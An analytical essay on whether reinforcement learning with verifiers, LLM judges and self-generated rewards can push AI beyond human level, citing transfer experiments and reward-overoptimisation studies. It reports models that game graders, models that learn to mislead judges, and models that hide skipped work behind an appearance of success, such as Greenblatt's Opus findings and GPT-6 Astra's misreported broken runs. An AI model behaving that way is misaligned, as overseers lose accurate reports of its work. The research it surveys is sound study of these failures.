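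This is a counterexample to the claim that only verifiers give a usable signal, and it applies to work people judge by taste, where verifiers are hardest to find. But a reward for resembling an author peaks at human level, when nobody can tell the passage from the author's own work. Going further would require a recogniser that could pick out writing better than any in its training data.

Nostalgebraist's point about combinations might help a little, because a model that has never seen a certain author write without lapses may still recognise what that would look like. It is unclear whether the model's judgement stays sound far outside the training text, and heavy training would exploit any mistakes. For example, a passage stuffed with the author's favourite phrases could easily score higher than one the author actually wrote.

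### What a weak grader leaves untaught

Nostalgebraist is much less hopeful about the graders that developers actually use. In nostalgebraist's view, "the highly dubious wisdom of the RL graders" limits the new abilities. A model can become extremely good at satisfying a grader without becoming good at anything the grader overlooked.

The essay on graded episodes uses the mannerisms of recent chatbots to explain how this could happen. Like many others, nostalgebraist suspects that LLM judges rewarded a few simple verbal tricks. The essay calls the resulting habits reflexes because they stay the same whatever the circumstances. Claude Fable 5 can explain accurately why a mannerism irritates a particular reader, and then use it again in the next reply. Pleasing the judge never required this understanding of readers, so training never connected it to the model's writing.

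GRPO makes this worse, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt uses the trick and gets full marks. The easiest way of satisfying the judge then limits how good the model's work becomes, and that limit may be far below the best work the judge could recognise. A commenter objected that the judges must also respond to substance, since models would otherwise do little but perform the tricks. That seems right, and it suggests that a model trained with a weak judge learns some real skill along with the tricks.

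Nostalgebraist has also tried an informal experiment. In one version, Claude repeatedly submitted work, received a score from an LLM judge and tried to raise it. The results met the rubric's literal requirements but missed its purpose. In the other, Claude got no scores, read the rubric as a description of what nostalgebraist wanted and used its own judgement. The work was perhaps slightly worse by the judge's standards but "vastly superior" by nostalgebraist's. The judge was sometimes the same model that did the work, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. Nostalgebraist says this evidence is anecdotal. It also concerns how a trained model behaves when given a score, not what the model would learn from one.

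Another user's trial suggests something similar. The user gave Claude Opus 5 and Sol the same loosely defined programming tasks, where the quality of the product depended on how it felt to use. Opus worked for 90 minutes, testing its product as a user would, studying screenshots and making revisions. Sol finished in 30 minutes and ignored large parts of the instructions, including a request for extensive research before starting. Its product worked but was much further from being ready to release. The user guessed that Anthropic's training includes a model's verdict on whether work looks polished, while Sol had learned to satisfy a checklist. This is only a guess, based on a handful of tasks and no knowledge of either company's training. If it is right, Opus learned something from a better judge that Sol did not learn from tests alone.

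Developers can respond by improving the graders. Nostalgebraist's point gives them a reason to do so, but doesn't show that they will fail. It supports the ceiling argument only if graders improve more slowly than the models they are used to train, or stop improving.

### Good advice and bad code

The gap between knowledge and behaviour is especially clear in coding agents. Nostalgebraist complains that they know the principles of maintainable code (code that other people can understand and change later) but do not follow them.

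METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, measured something close to this. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to AI agents from early 2025. The agents often wrote code that worked, but the projects could not easily use it as it was because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how useful agents are in practice. These agents are now old, so the result is better evidence of what tests miss than of how current models perform.

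METR's tasks do not show whether the agents knew better, but nostalgebraist's account of data analysis is more useful on this point. Without detailed instructions about good practice, Claude does the calculations correctly and then reliably finds an "interesting" trend. It might divide 15 data points into three improvised subgroups, some with three or four points, and announce a difference between them. When challenged, it explains exactly what was wrong, chooses the right statistical test, and finds a p-value of 0.47, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly half the time.

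Nostalgebraist describes a similar pattern in programming, where an agent sometimes bluffs its way through a hard task until the user sends an angry message. The agent may then slow down, check its assumptions and do much better work. So it already had at least part of the ability it seemed to lack, but training had not made it use that ability by default.

Another LessWrong user's best guess is that models write messy code because they never have to maintain their own code during training. As an invented example, suppose a shortcut saves 10 minutes today but adds 5 minutes to every later change. After two changes the saving is gone, and after twenty the shortcut has added 100 minutes of work to save 10. If a training episode ends when the tests pass, it includes the time saved but none of the time added later, so reinforcement learning will favour the shortcut even if the model can explain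 why it is a bad idea.

The same user expected code to become very clean once training included longer projects in which models had to build on their own work. After that, it might drift towards patterns that suit many AI agents working together, which people might not find clean. Someone else expected a quicker solution, because language models can already review code well enough to catch many of these problems, and developers could use their reviews as a reward. That would take tedious engineering but no new technique, and companies would do it once good code attracted more customers than high benchmark scores did. Formal proofs of correctness are another possibility, since a proof checker is very hard to fool. But someone first has to specify what "correct" means, and most real systems may have no short specification.

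According to these replies, the neglect of maintainability is a gap in the scoring that developers can close. If so, it supports the ceiling argument only until they close it. The replies also make the rubric explanation of Sol's design skill more plausible, because a laboratory that wanted to fix this problem would reward models for good code reviews.

Nostalgebraist's praise for Sol's design advice is compatible with the complaint about agents' code, because giving advice and writing code are different activities. In conversation, the user asks for the model's knowledge of design and gets it. A coding run is much closer to the model's training episodes, so the habits that training rewarded are likely to return. The skill would then transfer only patchily, appearing when somebody asks for it but not always when the work requires it.

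### Limits and speeds

Nostalgebraist's remaining objection is to a way of reasoning that both sides use. It goes back to the 2021 draft, which set out the case for expecting human-level AI from ever larger language models in four steps: prediction error will keep falling as developers add computing power and text; it might fall until only true randomness remains; a model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities; and those abilities will arrive fast enough to matter.

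Nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. Knowing where the process ends doesn't tell us how much more computing power a noticeable gain in intelligence takes. If it takes 10 times as much, the trend matters soon, but if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as much, the trend will never matter. Most of the interesting abilities might even depend on the last bit of error, which is too small to measure with any ordinary test.

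The draft's estimate of the speed was badly wrong. It predicted that larger language models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that their abstract reasoning would yield little. Later models owe much of their reasoning to reinforcement learning, not just size, but the forecast was about what people would get from language models, and they got much more than it predicted. The logical point still holds, though it applies to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts.

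Nostalgebraist returned to the point in 2026, in a comment about what reinforcement learning does to a model's character. Many people had reasoned about what a model would become "in the limit", when reinforcement learning had shaped it more than anything else. Nostalgebraist replied that "the relative speeds of different trends determine everything here", and that you can't tell which trend will reach its end point first by studying each end point separately. In 2023, nostalgebraist would have found it plausible that reaching today's benchmark scores would require reinforcement learning to dominate training completely, but that prediction would have been false.

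The ceiling argument is also about a limit, the point at which a grader can no longer rank a model's work. In the earlier example, the best human essayist is 2 standard deviations above the model's starting average, and each round of training adds 1.25. Suppose the judge can rank essays correctly only up to 1.5 standard deviations above that average. If the judge never improves, the model stops at 1.5, below the best human. If better models make better judges and the judge's limit rises by 0.5 a round, the model reaches 2.5 after two rounds and passes the best human. If the limit rises by only 0.05 a round, the model needs ten rounds just to match the best human.

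In every version, the imperfect judge eventually limits the model's progress, but in some the model never matches the best human and in others it passes them almost at once. No version produces a foom, because after the first rounds the model improves only as fast as its judge, by a fixed amount each round. For a foom, the judge's rate of improvement would have to rise as the model improved.

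## Whether training on checkable tasks improves work that cannot be checked

Nostalgebraist's conversations about software design are one person's evidence that training on scored tasks improves performance on unscored ones. AI already has considerable skill that could carry over. In mathematics, where work can be checked exactly, it has solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

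### Proofs that people had not found

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space, so that level has almost no room left to measure progress. Because people already knew the answers, even a perfect score would not show that a model surpasses the best mathematicians, and open problems are a better test of that.

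On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal Claude model. If you rotate ordinary space about a vertical axis, the horizontal plane through the origin is an "invariant subspace" because every point in it stays in it. An infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has infinitely many directions but keeps ordinary lengths and angles. The problem was to determine whether every bounded linear transformation of such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed a transformation that has no such subspace.

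The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A checker only confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. Here it would have been easy to state the result for Banach spaces by mistake, a wider class than Hilbert spaces for which mathematicians found similar counterexamples in the 1980s. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three separate proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. When they deleted the word "closed", which makes the claim false, the proof failed as it should.

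OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came two days later. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, with no creases in the correspondence. An internal OpenAI model found spaces that match it continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The accompanying papers also contain an argument that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

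In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) that Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude and released millions of lines of Lean code to verify it. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long. In August an unreleased Claude model had raised the share of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof.

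So AI mathematics is not capped at the level of the best humans. Ruthenis had already predicted superhuman but "workmanlike" mathematics built from known parts, and at least one of the new proofs fits that description. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, points out that one of OpenAI's two routes follows a research programme that Morrison helped to develop and uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with two other mathematicians. (The Lean proof takes the other route, and this one has none so far.) Still, the people who developed those parts had not managed to combine them into a disproof. If a model can get this far with known parts, the limit Ruthenis describes is fairly loose.

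These results also make the distinction between checkable and uncheckable work less clear. A proof checker can verify a finished proof, but it can't judge which approach looked promising, which intermediate result was worth a week of work, or when to give up. Mathematicians call skill at those choices taste. A model that finds long proofs must be making such choices well, and rewarding it for finished proofs can train that skill without anyone grading each choice. It is still unclear whether the skill carries over to tasks where nobody can check the end result either.

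### Whether RLVR creates ability or makes it reliable

If RLVR only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do, there may not be much new skill to transfer. Researchers have argued about this since early 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

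pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a test with two problems, and a model whose chance of solving each changes with training as follows.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good with one attempt each, but the untrained model is far ahead with a hundred, because it will probably solve problem B at least once and the trained model never will. GRPO could easily produce this result. At a 2% success rate, all 16 attempts in a group fail 72% of the time, so problem B usually provides no training signal, while training on problem A keeps strengthening a style of reasoning that does not work on B.

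In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, reported this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained versions solved more problems. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the originals caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the original 32-billion-weight model scored about 9 points higher than the trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had mostly made the models quicker to find solutions they could already produce, and had slightly reduced the range of problems they could solve.

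In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia responded with *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They suspected that earlier runs had been too short and had covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its pass@1 rose by roughly 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some puzzles that the original failed on every attempt, however many it made. The range of problems the model could solve grew most in areas where the original had been weakest. In mathematics, where the original was already strong, pass@k at high k sometimes did not improve.

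The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, and two later experiments help to explain why. In September 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two in a row. The model learned to chain more operations than it had practised, and this skill carried over to a different kind of puzzle if the model already knew that puzzle's basic moves. In December Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so that they knew exactly what pretraining had contained. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do when the problems were just beyond their existing ability. It helped them apply a method in a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting.

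All of these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can run the same comparison on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because the companies have not released the versions from before reinforcement learning.

Task length also matters a lot. Suppose a project has a series of steps that must all be right, and the model already gets each step right most of the time.

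| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 1 in 10⁴⁶ |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

Going from 90% to 99.9% per step doesn't create a new ability in Yue's sense, since the model could already take each step. But it can turn a project that would almost never succeed into one that often does. Real projects don't require every step to be right the first time, because people and models can notice mistakes and go back, though noticing mistakes is a skill that also has to be reliable. A step the model would never take stays out of reach in either case. But this can change during training, because as unlikely steps become common, the model begins to try combinations of them that it would almost never have tried before.

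Another reason to value reliability, especially in uncheckable work, is that a high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can find the one good answer among a hundred. A verifier can do this in mathematics, but with a business plan or a historical argument, somebody has to read all hundred and may choose wrongly, so the first or second attempt needs to be good. If RLVR makes a model more reliable outside the tasks it was trained on, that is a real gain even if the pretrained model could already produce every good answer.

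### Experiments on transfer

In July 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues directly tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They first looked at more than 20 public reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. Those models differed in many ways, so they then trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating worked solutions. The reinforcement copy did as well as before or better on scientific questions, coding, planning tasks for agents and following instructions. The imitation copy often got worse at tasks it had previously done well.

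This is good evidence that skills carry over at least partly. It may also explain why people's impressions differ, since many of the public "reasoning models" of 2025 learned by imitating a stronger model and had little reinforcement learning of their own.

A month earlier, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues had found more uneven transfer across six kinds of task. Mathematics, code and science improved even when the model was trained on other fields. Logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables improved substantially only when the model was trained on that same kind of task. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which includes much more mathematics, code and science than the other three. If they are right, training should transfer more easily to law or history than to a subject hardly anyone has written about, and original research tends to involve such subjects.

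But these experiments measured transfer to tasks with answer keys or automatic scores. In a planning benchmark, for example, the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't. Such tasks are a natural choice because they are easy to score, but the results cover only skills that can be checked, even though the model wasn't trained on them. Testing transfer to essays or research proposals requires blinded experts, as in the software design experiment outlined earlier, and they must grade the work of every copy of the model.

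### Professional work

Tests on real jobs get closer to uncheckable work, but what the models practised on is unknown. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff wrote rubrics listing what they would expect from a colleague, and a task counted as safe to hand over only if the output met every item.

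Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on average. Both models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to exercise judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, where a human designer made a simple one.

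The research tasks are the most relevant to self-improvement. The models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that could be run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. This is close to nostalgebraist's complaint about invented trends in data. It is an odd mistake for a system that does research-level mathematics, since a junior researcher would probably have been suspicious of so many missing answers.

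Newer models have not closed the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capability. None met the standard for employees.

A 65% score is hard to interpret, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met mostly the easy items. If a task has ten items and a model meets each one independently, a model with a 65% chance on each item meets all ten about 1% of the time, and one with a 95% chance does so 60% of the time. A fairly steady rise in quality could therefore look like no automation for a long time and then a lot of it. Epoch has already seen this happen once. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and staff now leave part of that work to the model.

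The result also doesn't show how much of the 65% came from transfer, because developers may have trained on office tasks like these with LLM judges, and pretraining contributes as well. It does rule out a strong version of transfer, in which a model that is superhuman at proofs becomes at least a competent colleague in everything else.

AI models' skill is uneven even across fields where computers can check the work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable 5.1's 167. The later GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields including law, finance and chip design, but it was also bad at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on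 GDPx*). If all these models drew on one general skill that any verifier could train, OpenAI's lead in mathematics should have brought a lead in programming. What each company chose to train its models on seems to matter a good deal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the writer Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and "jagged" means that this one is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is hardly better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but much better on long, complex or difficult tasks.

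### Not trying

Some of the unevenness may come from low effort rather than a lack of skill. Greenblatt observed that models barely try on conceptual and writing tasks. In his essay for Redwood Research, he treats this as a failure to draw out ability that the models may well have. He also thinks its causes are partly separate from those of the models' tendency to make their work look more successful than it is.

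That second habit does seem to transfer. Greenblatt suspects that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and not mentioning the omission. He describes the result as a fairly general tendency to seek the appearance of success, and he sees it across different types of task. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often left out substantial parts and didn't say so. When he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't.

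Greenblatt's impression is that models are improving faster at seeming useful than at being useful, particularly on work that is hard to check. He has also found that an AI reviewer's opinion of a piece of work can be a surprisingly poor guide to the progress made, because runs that cheat get less done but look better. An experiment that used such a reviewer to score tasks the model wasn't trained on could therefore report strong transfer when only the presentation had improved.

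Greenblatt based this mostly on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and his use of AI is unusual because he leaves it to work alone for long stretches on very difficult projects. He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost gone, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for the models he used. He thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts themselves often disagree.

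That year runs into 2027. So far, the evidence fits his more pessimistic expectation for hard-to-check work better than a quick fix, since Epoch found the same split between defined and open-ended tasks in models several releases later. But Epoch measured only the quality of the work, so its results don't show whether a model produced a cluttered chart because it made little effort or because it couldn't recognize the clutter.

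### What reinforcement learning costs

Transfer also has to be possible with a practical amount of computing power. In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much a model gains from scaling up reinforcement learning, mainly from charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. The charts showed scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Letting o1 think for 100 times as long raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take around 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

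Ord argued that companies had not noticed the expense of scaling reinforcement learning because they started out spending almost nothing on it. Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit, and the cost of reinforcement learning grows tenfold at each step.

| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
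| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The early tenfold increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive, and each later one makes it nearly ten times as expensive. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had reached this point in July 2025. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase, which is not feasible. He concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over and that most further progress from computing power would come from letting models think longer, which users must pay for on every task.

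If Ord's rates held, the prospects for transfer would be especially poor. His figures imply that a tenfold increase in spending adds about 16 points on the trained test. With a transfer ratio of 0.3, the invented value from the earlier example, the same increase would add about 5 points on an untrained task.

Progress since then has been much faster than Ord's analysis suggested. Eleven months later, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Ord may still have read the charts correctly, because his rates describe one recipe applied to one family of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to large bets on pretraining and alignment as well as on reinforcement learning, but OpenAI gives no breakdown. A better pretrained model succeeds more often at the start, so it learns more from each batch of attempts. Better problems or algorithms also produce more improvement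 from the same computing power. The forecast of a slowdown assumed that none of this would change quickly enough to matter, and it was wrong about mathematics. Published figures don't show whether the underlying rate has improved or the companies have simply paid for more of everything.

### How far it goes

Skills learned on checkable tasks can carry over to other tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved a model at other things, and models rewarded for finished proofs have evidently learned to make many intermediate choices that were not scored. But transfer is weaker for tasks less like the training tasks, and it depends on what pretraining covered. The model that is best at mathematics still cannot do a research assistant's job to Epoch's standard.

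The controlled experiments varied the training but scored the models on tasks with checkable answers, while the tests of professional work applied human standards to models whose training is secret. Neither gives a transfer ratio for work that only people can judge, which is the measurement that would matter most. The first skill to measure would be research judgement, meaning the ability to choose which experiment is worth running and to recognise when a surprising result is only due to a broken setup. An AI that is supposed to improve itself would need to do both, and GPT-6 Astra got the second one wrong.

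## Rewards and tasks made by the models themselves

Training a skill that has no answer key, such as research judgement, still requires scores. Experts are too slow and expensive to grade millions of attempts, so researchers have tried letting models produce the scores, and sometimes the tasks as well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of these methods, sorts them into five levels by how much of the learning process people still control. The ceiling argument depends more on whether training on the scores can give a model knowledge that its grader lacks.

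### How judges fail under heavy training

A model that trains too long against a reward model gets worse, but measuring this with human raters would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its preferences as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the gold model, using about 90,000 comparisons, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

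The imitation's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers according to the imitation, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the imitation's errors reduce that rate. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 answers gives the largest possible gain, 1.0, while choosing the best of 60,000 gives 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

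Larger imitations had higher peaks. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same d as one with 1.2 billion, so the judge did not fail any sooner with a stronger student. This is mildly encouraging for self-improvement, though both models are tiny by today's standards.

The height of the peak also depends on how much data the judge learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

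gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, or d². Once K passes log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and may do harm. More data helps very slowly. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴ of them, which is a trillion. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that no method of using the comparisons can beat this limit. Their result doesn't prove the ceiling argument, because it assumes that nobody has any information about an answer's quality beyond the comparisons. Real judges don't satisfy this assumption, since pretraining gives a language model a good deal of information about quality. The limit also applies to the gain over one fixed starting model, and a developer can collect new comparisons and repeat the process from a higher average, as in the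 earlier essay example.

### Language models as judges

Developers often give an LLM judge a rubric. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which a strong model writes criteria for each question with the help of a reference answer, and a judge scores every attempt against those criteria. On medical and scientific questions, this consistently worked better than asking a judge for an overall score.

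According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), model judges can be badly overconfident, the order of the options affects their verdicts, and a single token can fool them. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) adds that judges give the same maximum mark to many strong answers that differ in quality. GRPO learns only from differences between marks, so it can't learn from such a judge once the answers it compares all get the maximum.

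A strong judge can still teach a weak model a lot. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a simple program can't check. The judges had no reference answers. To make the best judge, the researchers collected the small model's attempts, had a 120-billion-weight model mark them right or wrong, and trained a 32-billion-weight model to give the same marks.

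| What scored the attempts | Average score on five mathematics competitions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model before this training) | 35.2 |
| The best conventional reward model | 36.1 |
| The small model itself | 38.8 |
| The small model, after training to judge its own attempts | 37.8 |
| The 32-billion-weight model, without extra training | 41.9 |
| The 32-billion-weight model, after training to judge the small model's attempts | 43.4 |

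The best judge did better than a rule-based verifier with known answers. Training with that verifier on easily checked problems brought the same model to 39.6. The judge's result is clear evidence against the premise that only verifiers give a usable signal.

But it is weaker evidence for self-improvement. The judge was about 19 times as large as its student, and Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that such a gap is essential for good results. The small model gained 3.6 points from its own verdicts, so it could recognise some good work that it didn't reliably produce. Training it to judge its own work better brought no further gain. A company's best model has no stronger model to learn from, so its position is closer to the third and fourth rows of the table than to the last.

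Mathematics also has right answers, even when they are hard to check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead used general requests from users, repeating Gao's design with modern judges. The gold judge was again a 120-billion-weight model, and the training judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. When the training judges gave marks without reasoning first, most of the models they trained eventually got 9 out of 9 from them, while their marks from the gold judge fell. Larger training judges only delayed the fall. Rubrics written by the gold judge raised a 14-billion-weight judge's agreement with it from 87.8 to 89.7 (100 is perfect agreement), but the model trained against that judge still ended up reward hacking.

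With judges that reasoned before marking, the gold score rose as well, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to mislead the gold judge too. One of them, an 8-billion-weight Llama model, beat the baseline about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark that used a different judge, which placed it above Google's Gemini 2.5. Warning the gold judge about the trick in its instructions did not help. Claims of progress on open-ended work are therefore open to doubt if they depend only on an LLM judge's scores.

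The damage can also appear in behavior the judge doesn't assess. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports training a model for Indian languages against a judge of general helpfulness. Before this training, the model used the English script in 98.6% of cases where it was supposed to. Afterwards it did so in 24.5%, and it often copied the Indian-language source text instead.

An LLM judge can correctly reward answers better than any it could produce, as long as it can recognise that they are better. Reasoning for longer somewhat improves its ability to recognise them. In Liu's experiments, a judge that reasoned for about 980 tokens agreed with the gold judge more often than one that reasoned for about 40.

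### Training on the majority answer

Without a stronger judge, a model's answers can still be compared with each other. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-weight model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every solution that agreed with it, so they didn't need to know the correct answers.

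At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. The model's average accuracy on three competitions it had not trained on peaked at roughly double its starting level. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earned the maximum reward, because 32 identical answers always agree with the majority.

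Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. Developers can set aside a few problems with known answers (1% of the set was enough) and stop training when accuracy on them peaks. They can train on the original model's majority answers and never update those answers. Or they can train only on the easiest third of the problems, judged by how often the model's attempts agree.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of a dozen wrong answers 5% of the time. The most common answer in 32 attempts is almost certainly right, and training on it can bring the model close to 100% on that problem. But if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the most common answer is usually wrong and training reinforces the mistake.

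The signal is better than a single attempt by the model, but no better than a vote among its attempts. This is the gain in reliability that Yue and colleagues described. A self-improvement loop would require the votes to become more accurate as the model improved, by enough to keep adding to its skill. The experiment gives little sign of that, because fixed answers from the original model worked about as well as continually updated ones.

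### A critic with an outside check

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, split the judge's job in two. Their method, reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, starts from the observation that an answer with many requirements is fully correct only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

score = the lowest result on any single check

A critic therefore only has to find one failure. For example, one model writes a short biography, and a second model, the critic, picks out one claim that is probably false. A validator separate from both models then checks the claim in Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the writer gets 0; if it is true, the scores are reversed. Both models train on the results, so the critic learns where the writer tends to go wrong and the writer learns to make fewer mistakes.

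In eight-sentence biographies written by a model with 8 billion weights, the share of factual claims that were correct rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every claim in every biography raised the share to 86.7% and took 5.7 times as many look-ups. A conventional reward model reached 72.3%. The gains were much smaller in programming, where the critic proposes a test that the code might fail. The average score over several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran a fixed set of tests reached 55.9, but Wu and colleagues used only 9% as many training problems as that method did.

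They also disabled parts of the system to see which mattered. When the validator gave random verdicts, a 4-billion-weight model ended up slightly less accurate than before training. When they froze the critic, accuracy was high, at 82.5%, but only because the writer wrote less. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training. With a critic that kept learning, the average was 21.6.

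This signal can contain information that neither model has, because the critic only has to flag a possible error for the validator to check. It is still limited to the information the validator has or can find, which for biographies means Wikipedia, and errors the critic doesn't flag aren't penalized. Research may be more promising, because the validator can be an experiment. When GPT-6 Astra reported a discovery that was really an effect of its own token limit, a critic could have proposed that the missing answers came from the limit, and a rerun with more tokens would have shown whether they did. Nobody would need to know the answer beforehand, but each check would take the compute of a full rerun. And a critic that can catch false findings may not be able to identify which true ones are valuable.

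### Tasks a model sets itself

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, also removes the human-written problems. One model sets and solves the tasks. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then gets two of these three pieces and has to supply the third by predicting the output, finding an input that would produce it, or writing a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

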